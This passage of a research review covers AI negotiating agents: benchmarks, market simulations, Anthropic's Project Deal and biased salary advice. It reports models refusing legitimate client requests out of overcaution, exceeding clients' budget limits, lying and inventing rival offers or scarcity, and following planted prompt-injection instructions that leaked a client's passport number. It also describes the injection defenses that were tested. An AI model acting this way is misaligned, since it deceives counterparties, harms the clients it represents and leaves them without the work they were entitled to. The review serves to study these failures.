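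### PieArena and the business students

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, used exercises adapted from MBA negotiation courses, which let them compare models with people who had studied negotiation. The exercises included job offers and a licensing deal as well as price haggling, and the two sides had up to six rounds to agree. The researchers started with 326 models and kept 13 after tests that included walking away when no good deal existed.

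The models negotiated in three kinds of pairing. In *mirror-play*, a model faced a copy of itself, which showed how much joint value the pair could find. In *cross-play*, different models competed. In *human–LM play*, students negotiated with GPT-5.

For cross-play, Zhu and colleagues built a ranking method that uses the surplus share in each deal. It gives every model a skill score and predicts model A's share against model B as

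- A's expected share = 1 / (1 + e^−x)
- x = A's skill − B's skill + an adjustment for who speaks first + an adjustment for the role and exercise

With no adjustments, the method predicts an even split between models of equal skill, and about 60% for the stronger model when its skill score is 0.4 higher. It picks the skill scores that best fit all the negotiations at once. Elo, the rating system used in chess, instead updates scores after every game, so the order of the games can change the result.

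GPT-5 was the clear leader at price haggling. With several issues to settle, the leading models were too close to separate.

Zhu and colleagues also tested each model with an added set of prompts, or *scaffolding*. One part had the model track the negotiation and infer the other side's preferences, and another had it plan goals and tactics for each round. In mirror-play over a job offer with several issues, they compared the models with 23 pairs of students. The figures are joint gains as a share of the maximum possible.

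| Negotiators | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Student pairs | 87.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without scaffolding, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse. With it, none of the 13 models did significantly worse than the students. Scaffolding helped weaker models most and made no detectable difference to GPT-5.

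The scaffolding may have helped where Cosentino's template failed because it made the model keep a plan and an up-to-date picture of the other side, while the template covered only one exchange at a time. Cosentino and colleagues had concluded that models needed help coordinating concessions over several turns. However, the studies used different models and exercises, so the comparison is only suggestive.

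When students negotiated directly with GPT-5, the result depended on the exercise. Over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%, and its lead was significant with or without scaffolding. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students, who had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, took 53.8% and GPT-5, with scaffolding, took 46.2%. That difference was not statistically significant, but the main analysis included only 40 negotiations, so the result doesn't show that the two were equally good.

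In the property negotiations, the students were always the sellers and GPT-5 was always the buyer, so its lead may partly reflect an easier role. A comparison in which students sold to other students would have helped to settle this, but the researchers didn't run one.

Some models that negotiated well also lied. The researchers used language models to judge lying and checked those judgments against human ratings. The judges' lie rates were about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Models that lied more than their opponents took somewhat more of the surplus. Lying was often more common in price haggling, where claims about costs or rival quotes are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 50% in price haggling and 23% in negotiations over several issues.

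### Equal totals, different behavior

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared people and models in a three-player game. Each player started with ten chips of each color. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, while the other colors had private values between $0.10 and $1.00. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as three red chips for two green ones, and either of the others could accept. The game lasted nine turns.

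The researchers first had groups of people play, then gave the same chips and values to groups of models. They also wrote a Bayesian trading program for the game. It assigned a probability to every combination of values that the other players might have, and looked for the swap with the highest expected profit, which is the chance that someone accepts times the gain if they do. Whenever a player accepted or refused a swap, the program ruled out the values that didn't fit that choice. It assumed that players take any profitable swap they have the chips for, so if someone refused to give one red chip for two green ones, a red chip had to be worth at least $1.00 to that player.

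The Bayesian traders earned the most. In the two-color version, they achieved 74% of the gains that a planner who knew everyone's values could have produced. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

But GPT-4o and the people traded differently. People tended to propose swapping similar numbers of chips, which suggests that they cared about looking fair. Both language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and many of their proposals would have lost them money. Other players rarely refused the models' offers. The Bayesian traders asked for more chips than they offered, and other players often refused.

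A group of GPT-4o players earned about as much as a group of people, but GPT-4o matched people only in that sense. When one player makes an overgenerous offer, another player in the group profits, so the group's total can hide bad trades. The experiment didn't test GPT-4o in a group with two people or two Bayesian traders, who might accept its overgenerous offers.

Claims that models "match" human negotiators therefore rest on quite different comparisons:

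| Comparison | People and number of negotiations | Stakes for the people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, job offer | 23 pairs of MBA students; 20 negotiations per model | Course credit, feedback and a cash lottery | GPT-5 pairs found more joint gains |
| Zhu and colleagues, property price | MBA students; 68 negotiations with GPT-5 | The same | GPT-5 took the larger share |
| Zhu and colleagues, second job offer | MBA students; 40 negotiations with GPT-5 | The same | No significant difference |
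| Qian and colleagues, chips | 216 Americans recruited online; 144 games, replayed by models | $4 plus trading profits, $12.24 on average | GPT-4o groups earned about as much |

None of these people were professional negotiators, and none stood to lose a job, a home or a large contract. The MBA students are the stronger baseline. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students performed comparably to professionals.

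Shah and colleagues compared people with four language models, and their results were less favorable to the models. People adapted to how much bargaining power they had, while the models fixed on prices at the extremes of the zone of possible agreement, however much power they had. They also found that better models were no better at negotiating, which doesn't fit the large gaps between models later found in PieArena and TERMS-Bench.

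### Language models against negotiating programs

The Bayesian traders' success raises the question of whether a company should use a language model to bargain when a specialized program could do it. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, by de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, tested this in a simulated freight market in November 2026. Shippers and carriers bargained only over the price of moving a load, and each negotiated with several possible partners at once. An algorithm then paired them up, favoring cheap carriers for shippers and high-paying shippers for carriers, so an agent could agree on a price and still lose the job to a rival.

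The researchers first ran a tournament among nine programs that didn't use language models. One of them, trained by reinforcement learning in one-on-one negotiations, got work as a carrier in 62% of rounds when the market was balanced. This fell to 16% when shippers were scarce, because the program had never had to compete with other carriers for a customer. One-on-one tests such as the Yale tournament can't reveal this kind of failure.

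Nine language models then entered smaller markets, where each competed for partners with three of the programs. One program, OPT2, fitted a straight line to the other side's past offers to predict what that side would accept next. It then weighed each possible price by the chance of acceptance, much as the Bayesian traders did. Another, ML2, learned to imitate OPT2's offers, and the third followed simple rules for conceding.

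The language models did significantly worse than OPT2 and ML2 in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. They did worse than the simple rules in ten comparisons and better in four, and four results were unclear. Two of those four wins mean little, because the rule-based carrier lost money on average and a model could beat it by failing to get work and scoring zero.

Llama 3.3 70B did best. Its average profit as a shipper was the highest of any participant, at $1,264 against $1,149 for OPT2, though the difference was not significant. DeepSeek-R1 70B got work in only 2.5% of rounds because it kept exceeding the 90-second time limit on the researchers' computer, so its result reflects the hardware more than its bargaining.

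All nine models were open-weight, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and were much less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Each had a single fixed prompt. The researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight negotiation. The task also suited the programs because every offer was a number, so they didn't need to read a contract or answer an argument, which they couldn't do.

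## How model negotiators are led into bad deals

A language model responds to words as well as prices, so the other side can try to influence it with arguments, pleas and threats. But some bad deals happen without any trickery, because the model ignores a limit its client has set.

### Breaking the client's limits

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a shopper and a shop both use AI to negotiate. They collected the retail prices of 100 real cars, homes and electronic devices, and had GPT-4o estimate a wholesale price for each. Nine models negotiated over 50 of these products, each playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale price, and it was told never to sell below it. The buyer was given one of five budgets, from 20% above retail to 20% below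 wholesale, and told never to exceed it.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article about the study, gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically cost $1,000. The buyer's agent agreed to pay $900.

The frequency of such failures depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of negotiations as a buyer and sold below wholesale in 7.9% as a seller. For o3, the figures were 2.7% and 0.5%. All the overspending came from the three budgets below the retail price, so the overall rates understate the risk to a client with little money. At the tightest budget, every possible deal was a losing deal for at least one side.

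Zhu, Sun and colleagues also estimated the cost of having the weaker agent. When GPT-3.5 and two Qwen models bought from DeepSeek-R1, they paid 1 to 2% more than a copy of DeepSeek-R1 did. When they sold to it, they received 7 to 14% less. The 14% is a fall in the sale price, though the researchers call it a loss of profit, and profit would fall by much more. One product in their collection is a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale price of $21,596. At the average discounts in this comparison, DeepSeek-R1 would make about $3,750 selling the car and GPT-3.5 about $715.

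More recent models still break limits. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models in negotiations over refunds, medical bills, deposits and sales. Fifteen agreed to terms beyond the client's limit in 1 to 6% of negotiations, and the other two, both very small Qwen models, did so in 13% and 26%. When the client tightened the limit partway through, 13% of the deals that followed met the old limit but not the new one. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, found that even Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing deal in 8.9% of price negotiations when it had no specific information about the other side's reservation price.

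Written instructions don't reliably prevent this, as the losing deals that Bergemann and colleagues recorded also show. Software that checks every deal before it becomes binding is more dependable. Liu added such a check to Qwen3.5-9B, which removed nearly all unauthorized agreements. Training can also help. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer learned within a few rounds of training to stay within its budget almost every time.

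A check on a model's price limit can't stop the model from giving away everything up to that limit. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a 2026 test, four models bought products from a seller run by Gemini 3 Flash, which always opened above the buyer's reservation price. Almost every negotiation ended in a deal, but the buyers' shares of the surplus were mostly near zero. GPT-4.1 usually made little effort. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gathered information and pushed back, but got poor deals about 90% of the time. Instructions to fight for the client raised GPT-5.4's share of the surplus by 12 percentage points and barely changed GPT-4.1's.

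These results are far worse than those of the leading models in TERMS-Bench. The models and opponents differ, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. However, an opening price higher than the buyer can pay is an extreme case of anchoring.

### Pressure and persuasion

To measure the effect of pressure, Liu put each model through the same situations seven times, changing only the other side's tactic. A program with fixed rules played the other side. When a tactic relied on words alone, the program made the same concessions as when cooperating. Liu counted a negotiation as a success if the model reached a deal within the client's limits, or made no deal when none was possible, without exceeding its authority or revealing a secret. With a cooperative opponent, the models succeeded 38% of the time on average. The table shows changes from that rate in percentage points. Asterisks mark changes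 that were not statistically significant.

| Tactic | Success rate | Rate of broken limits, authority or secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Invented deadline | 0* | +1* |
| Invented law or policy | +1* | 0* |
| Pretext for requesting private facts | −3 | +4 |
| Extreme opening, slow concessions | −7 | +6 |
| Refusing to move and bluffing that the offer is final | −9 | +3* |
| Planted instruction | −12 | +16 |

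False urgency and invented authority had almost no effect, while tough bargaining that contained no planted instruction did more damage. When a company refused to move and claimed that there was nobody else to appeal to, the models escalated the complaint only 56% of the time, although they always could have. Telling an agent to test a "final" offer may therefore protect a client better than warning it about deadlines.

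These opponents used fixed message templates, whereas a skilled human would adapt. Microsoft also tested more inventive opponents, some of which used unfamiliar forms of manipulation. In negotiations over meeting times, these opponents substantially worsened the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the sales negotiations, results stayed about as poor as before, but buyers who already got almost none of the surplus could not do much worse.

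False claims about reputation and rivals work on some models. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft simulation, customers' agents chose between restaurants or building contractors, some of which advertised fake awards, invented reviews or spread scare stories about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. Fake credentials and reviews won extra business from two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The results show which suppliers the agents trusted, but they don't show how much the agents would concede, because the task was more about choosing a supplier than haggling.

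In the same simulation, agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the strongest biases toward the first proposal, although it resisted manipulation. A business could therefore win customers without lying, by answering quickly instead of offering a better price. An obvious safeguard would be to make the agent wait for several proposals.

Models also apply such pressure themselves. Shah and colleagues found that some models, most often o4-mini, invented alternative offers. In *EvoEmo* (2025), sellers optimized for profit learned to threaten price rises, invent scarcity and exaggerate demand. There is less evidence on appeals to sympathy. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) describes a "desperate" persona that can briefly make the other side yield but may also provoke resistance. A buyer might dismiss the seller's distress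 as a tactic, or take it as a sign that the price can't go lower.

### Planted instructions

A language model receives both its client's instructions and the other side's messages as text, and it can confuse the two. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. One agent in the MIT competition did well using it, and MIT Sloan lists it among the tactics that can be highly effective between AI agents.

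In Liu's tests, some negotiations contained a planted instruction that either asked for private facts or told the model to accept an offer. Models followed the instruction in 5 to 57% of these negotiations. One model, Gemma-4-12B, gave away its client's passport number and home address. Skill at the rest of the task offered limited protection, as Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the highest overall success rate but still complied 25% of the time.

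The strongest models in *Magentic Marketplace* were harder to fool. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o and the smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest business, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Liu didn't test any of the leading commercial models, so the figures of 5 to 57% may not apply to them.

Developers can train models to give the client's orders priority over any outside input. They can also put a filter between the model and the other side, or have software approve binding steps. Each measure solves only part of the problem. Liu's check on deals, for example, didn't stop disclosures because it didn't read the model's messages. The simplest way to keep an agent from disclosing a passport number while negotiating a phone bill is not to give it the number.

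### What the other side knows

An agent needs some idea of its client's reservation price, the worst price the client would accept, to recognize a losing deal, so this secret can't be kept from it entirely. Liu found that models revealed the reservation price in 2 to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model, and that 16 of the 17 models revealed it more often than they agreed to a worse one. In one case, an agent asked for a credit of $165 but added that its client would complain to the authorities if she got less than $145, and she ended up with $145.

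Liu tested the effect of adding one sentence that disclosed a negotiator's limit. A simple rule-based negotiator had averaged 70% of the available surplus, and with the disclosure its share fell to zero. For two language models, the share fell by about 30 percentage points, counting only negotiations that reached a deal both with and without the disclosure. These are worst-case figures, because Liu's opposing program always exploits a disclosed limit. But language models sometimes do so too. In the study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, some buyers revealed a budget above the retail price when the seller asked. The seller then raised its price towards that budget, and the buyer paid more than the advertised price.

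Erdogan and colleagues tested the effect of giving both sides more information. Each of ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, negotiated with copies of itself. In the *least* condition, each copy received only its own valuations. In the *coarse* condition, it also received a rough fact about the others, such as which of two goods they valued more, or whether any profitable price existed. In the *full* condition, it received the others' exact valuations.

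In the price negotiations, the last message could only accept or refuse, so the side that spoke first also had the last chance to make an offer. With two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers that made the only offer took 68.8% of the surplus in the coarse condition and 97.3% in the full one. The buyer gets a bad deal because the seller knows the buyer's limit and can make a final offer. Accepting isn't a mistake, since the buyer would earn nothing by refusing.

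Longer talks usually produced more even splits. Erdogan and colleagues measured balance as

- score = 4 × seller's share × buyer's share

An even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. With full information, Claude Opus 5.5's average score in completed deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7's deals remained lopsided with full information. With six messages, full information raised its deal rate from 80% to 100% but lowered its score in completed deals from 0.89 to 0.17.

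The other two games were an auction and a swap of two kinds of goods. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price in secret, and software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. The figures are joint gains as a share of the maximum.

| Game and model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swap, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
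| Swap, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

GPT-6 Sol found good swaps even with only coarse information. Given exact valuations, it more often responded to a good offer with a counteroffer that was better for itself but worse overall. In markets that gave the second player more room to make such counteroffers, that player gained 11.1 points and the first player lost 22.5. In the auction, sellers played by every model asked for larger markups when they had full information, and most buyers bid less, so many profitable sales failed. Exact valuations helped more in complicated trades. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, they increased joint gains for nine of the ten models.

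Knowing the other side's reservation price can leave a model negotiator worse off. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, gave only one side the other's exact reservation price and found that the uninformed side did better with all five models tested. When the seller had this information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers took 70% of the surplus and sellers took 29%; the rest was lost to failed deals. Uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's true limit about two-thirds of the time, while informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more.

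The rules probably explain part of the difference. Both sides in this experiment named their prices at the same time, and a deal closed at the midpoint once the prices crossed, so neither side could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The finding fits the failure of informed sellers in the car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues ran, but revealing a limit still isn't safe, because a person, a trading program or a better model may be able to exploit it.

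Prompting agents to be loyal has had mixed results. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) wrote seven rules for agents that represent a client, and found that fewer leaks came with more refusals of legitimate requests. When Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B these rules, it committed fewer breaches, but its deal rate fell from 59% to 26% and its overall success rate dropped by 7 points.

Another option is to give the information to a neutral party. Erdogan and colleagues tried a model mediator that knew both sides' exact valuations in the swap game and aimed to maximize joint gains. It came close to the maximum, while agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with coarse information.

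In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a related idea by recruiting 344 Americans online to negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half the experiment, both members of each pair that reached a deal then had separate private sessions with GPT-4.1, which proposed a revised contract that took effect only if both accepted. A buyer with an urgent deadline could now admit it to the model, because the seller could no longer use it to raise the price.

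Both sides accepted the revision 87% of the time. It rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. Satisfaction with the final agreement was 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than among pairs without this step. But the comparison pairs had no chance to revise their deals, so some of the benefit may have come from a second look at the contract rather than from the model.

### Does training for helpfulness make models give way?

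A common explanation for weak bargaining is that developers train models to please the person they are talking to, who in a negotiation is the opponent. Li and Shi call this training the root cause of disloyalty to clients, while *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) offers it only as a possible explanation for early concessions. Such training would explain the generous proposals that Qian and colleagues saw from GPT-4o, and the buyers in Microsoft's test who worked hard and still gave in.

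None of these studies tested the explanation directly, which would require comparing the same model before and after helpfulness training, with its other abilities unchanged. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) comes closer. It reports that a small model conceded too much in 17.3% of games at first and in 29.4% after learning to imitate examples. This shows that training can make a model more yielding, but the examples taught bargaining, not general helpfulness.

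Li and Shi's results are hard to square with their explanation that training makes assistants eager to please. Nine of their 13 models coped fairly well, and three failed by refusing too much. On a new set of test cases, the over-refusing models neglected legitimate requests 82% of the time and leaked secrets 1% of the time. Qwen3-32B coped fairly well but the later Qwen3.5-27B refused too much, so training can't make all assistants equally eager to please.

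False deadlines had almost no effect in Liu's tests, though emotional or urgent wording should have moved the models if they gave way to please the speaker. Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the written messages from negotiations between copies of GPT-5.2, leaving only the prices. This halved the uninformed buyer's advantage, but the uninformed seller kept most of its smaller one. The informed agents also often sent misleading messages, which a model eager to help its opponent wouldn't do.

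Helpful assistants also sometimes bargain hard. With full information, GPT-5.1 often held out until its last possible offer in the six-message negotiations, and in 76.5% of those last offers it demanded more than it had before. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 demanded so much in the auctions that they lost profitable sales.

Limited ability explains some bad deals better than agreeableness does. Across the models that Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested, negotiating skill correlated at 0.93 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and better negotiators generally made fewer costly errors. With so few models, that correlation can't rule out a contribution from helpfulness training. But a developer who assumes that agreeableness is the whole problem could end up with an agent that refuses its own client's requests and still fails to keep to the client's limit.

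## Who gains when one side has the stronger model

A client with a weaker model can lose money because the other side's model bargains better, even if nobody cheats and the client's model stays within every limit. Whether that is unfair depends on how a fair deal is defined, and several definitions are defensible.

### What a fair division could mean

The simplest standard is to split the surplus equally. In the bicycle sale, where the seller would accept as little as 60 and the buyer would pay up to 100, this gives a price of 80. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed another standard, which picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. For the bicycle, this also gives a price of 80, where each side gains 20 and the product is 400. At a price of 88, the gains are 28 and 12, and the product is 336.

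The two standards can differ when a dispute involves several issues. Suppose the buyer in the jersey dispute puts 75 points on the refund and 25 on having the seller's review retracted, while the seller puts 50 on keeping the money and 50 on keeping the review up. An impasse is worth zero to both.

| Outcome | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% refund, review stays up | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
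| Full refund, review stays up | 75 | 50 | 3,750 |

The highest equal score the two sides can reach is 60 each, with an 80% refund. The Nash solution is the full refund, because moving there from the equal split raises the buyer's score by a quarter and lowers the seller's by only a sixth. The Nash solution also doesn't require comparing one person's points with another's. If the seller had 200 points to distribute instead of 100, the product of the two scores would double for every deal, so the full refund would still have the highest product, but the equal split would change.

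Both standards take each side's fallback as given. If the neighbor had offered the bicycle's owner 40 instead of 60, the fair price would have been 70 instead of 80 under both. People with poor alternatives therefore get worse prices even from a fair agent.

Another idea of fairness compares people in the same role. Two sellers with identical bicycles and identical fallbacks should expect the same price, regardless of their gender, their language or the model they can afford. A market can break this rule even if it splits the surplus evenly between buyers and sellers on average, for instance if one seller gets 70% and the other 30%. Researchers can test whether a market follows the rule without knowing anyone's reservation price, by changing only the model or the client's name.

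Finally, a deal might count as fair because both sides accepted the procedure that produced it. In Yang and Nyarko's web-domain experiment, people who were offered a revised contract rated their agreements as fairer than people who weren't offered one did. But agreeing to a revision shows only that each side preferred it to the first deal, and people who had negotiated a bad price usually kept it.

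### Project Deal

The fullest test with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal*, run in December 2025 and published in April 2026. Sixty-nine employees who volunteered from the company's San Francisco office each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Their answers went into their agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees.

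Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged real goods for only one market, an all-Opus one, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants did not learn which market was real, or that the models differed, until they had completed a survey.

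| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received by a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid by a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a seven-point scale | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price estimates compare sales of the same item in different markets. The mean price was $20.05 (median $12), so the differences are worth 12 to 13% of an average sale. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. But the agents chose which deals to make, so the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding keen buyers.

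Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the effect of the buyer's model in the same-item comparison, probably because the two sets of deals involved different goods.

When both sides upgrade, the buyer's and seller's effects add up to a price change of only 23 cents, because each side's better bargaining nearly cancels the other's. Opus users completed more deals, but Haiku users may otherwise have made some of them. The real all-Opus market closed 186 deals and the other three markets averaged 199, so there is no sign that stronger agents increased the total number of deals, although one of those three was also all Opus.

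Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, but the ratings are weak evidence for this. The split would have been statistically significant by the usual test only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus. People were also ranking whole bundles of purchases and sales, and getting a book they wanted may have mattered more to them than paying $2 too much for it. But the survey showed participants their results from all four markets. An ordinary client sees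 only one result and would find it even harder to spot a bad price.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had asked for much higher prices in their interviews, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for that.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading cheap belongings with colleagues they would see again. Anthropic was also studying its own products, and it sells the model that did better. Still, random assignment makes the price gap hard to dismiss, and the gap agrees with simulations by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, in which weaker agents paid more and received less. The result fails the standard of equal treatment, because Haiku's clients did worse for a reason unrelated to them or their goods.

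### Clients who write better instructions

Equal access to a model would not guarantee equal results. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents won. Since all the participants had the same goal, different preferences should not have affected the results.

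The results nevertheless varied at least as much as when people haggled over the car themselves. According to Imas and colleagues, the personal characteristics of the people who wrote the agents' instructions explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about them. The writers' gender and personality helped predict how well their agents did, sometimes in the opposite direction from the human negotiations. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent to pursue what its client wants "machine fluency". Switching to better models made little difference.

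In Project Deal, the choice of model affected the results, but the instructions apparently did not. This may be partly because Claude interviewed everyone about what they wanted, while the Camry sellers and buyers had to write a strategy from scratch. Anthropic also tested only one feature of the instructions, their aggressiveness. If the interview does explain why the two studies differ, developers could reduce the disadvantage of people who write poor prompts by having the agent ask questions before it starts negotiating.

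### Salary advice for men and women

Models also treat clients differently when they know or can guess who the clients are. The clearest evidence comes from *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), a study of advice on job offers. The researchers sent 80,000 queries to four models on behalf of candidates with identical qualifications, indicating gender only through first names and pronouns. All four models advised men to ask for more than women.

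The average gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini in between. Llama was the oldest of the four, so newer models are not necessarily fairer. The models also suggested wider salary ranges for men. In an earlier set of 6,000 open-ended queries in which the candidates stated their gender, men's recommended salaries were $2,408 higher on average.

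The advice differed on more than pay. In the open-ended answers, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. When the four models had to rank 25 negotiable terms, the odds of remote or hybrid work ranking higher were 2.3 times as great for women as for men. Stock options, relocation assistance and severance pay ranked higher for men. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults which terms they associated with a breadwinner and which with a caregiver, and the models' rankings closely followed those stereotypes.

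Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about her own wishes is statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. They are responding to the defense that the models are predicting preferences, so if women on average care more about flexible hours, advice that reflects this might suit most of them. They also cite research in which the gap in preferences shrank once people saw how much family-friendly terms would reduce their later pay. The defense is weaker still for the salary figures, because a candidate who asks for less money does not automatically get more flexibility in return. An adviser that doesn't know a client's priorities can also ask about them.

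The audit used US jobs and stereotypically White names, and it measured the models' recommendations, not whether candidates followed them. A lower target matters only if people act on it, but earlier research has found that negotiators' expectations affect what they get.

### Ethnicity and migrant status

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, covered more kinds of clients. They asked four older models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini, what opening salary to request for junior and senior jobs in Denver. The user was male or female; Asian, Black, Hispanic or White; or an expatriate, a migrant or a refugee. Of 400 comparisons between members of the same category, 111 showed a significant difference, while chance would produce about 20 at the usual threshold. The models often suggested lower salaries for women, people of color and refugees,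 and higher ones for expatriates.

When Sorokovikova and colleagues combined the descriptions that had drawn the highest and lowest figures, the "male Asian expatriate" was advised to ask for significantly more than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. Because they chose the most extreme pair, the result shows how far the differences can add up but is weak evidence about typical users. Few people would describe themselves this way in one question, but they point out that an assistant with a memory may have picked up the same facts from earlier conversations.

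The same experiment shows that a standard benchmark can miss the problem. When the researchers assigned these identities to the models themselves and gave them a multiple-choice knowledge test, only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference.

There is less evidence on how models treat the other party. In a 2026 article in the journal *Mathematics*, Khaki and Choi had GPT-4 Turbo play male and female buyers and sellers from four racial groups. Each side made more profit when it knew the other's gender and race than when neither side knew. This suggests that the model used this information to bargain, but it does not show which groups lost as a result. Giving the buyer an additional persona to improve its strategy reduced the bias. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so newer models may behave differently.

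### The same haggling in another language

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, ran the same 12 Craigslist sales in English and Korean, with Gemini 3.6 Flash on both sides. Agents reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. The difference depended on how the researchers had told the buyer to behave:

| Buyer's instructions | Deal rate in English | Deal rate in Korean |
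|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| None | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

Buyers opened with almost the same offers in both languages, but Korean-speaking sellers then conceded much more than English-speaking ones. If the buyer's private target price was $100 and the seller's was $200, the average completed deal would have been about $151 in English and $126 in Korean. Korean-speaking sellers were therefore more likely to make a sale but got less money, while Korean-speaking buyers were more likely to get a deal and paid less.

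Part of the gap arose because, in English, buyers with no special instructions often mistook their target for an absolute limit and walked away. Eom and Khandwekar also translated the instructions, so the Korean word for "headstrong" may be milder than the English one. With Qwen3.7 Flash, the difference in deal rates was 13.9 points, and the margin of error extended down to zero.

In another experiment, language affected whether agents agreed but had no clear effect on how they divided the surplus. *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared English with Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati in 4,320 games between older OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one game, a player proposes how to divide 100 units, and both players get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Responders accepted 93.1% of proposals in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. In a buying and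 selling game with a surplus of 20, sellers gained an average of 7.1 in English and 7.9 to 8.2 in the other languages, a difference that could be due to chance.

Both experiments show that a company can't assume an agent tested only in English will treat customers using other languages the same way. They aren't evidence of how Korean or Indian people bargain.

### Can cheap agents narrow the gap?

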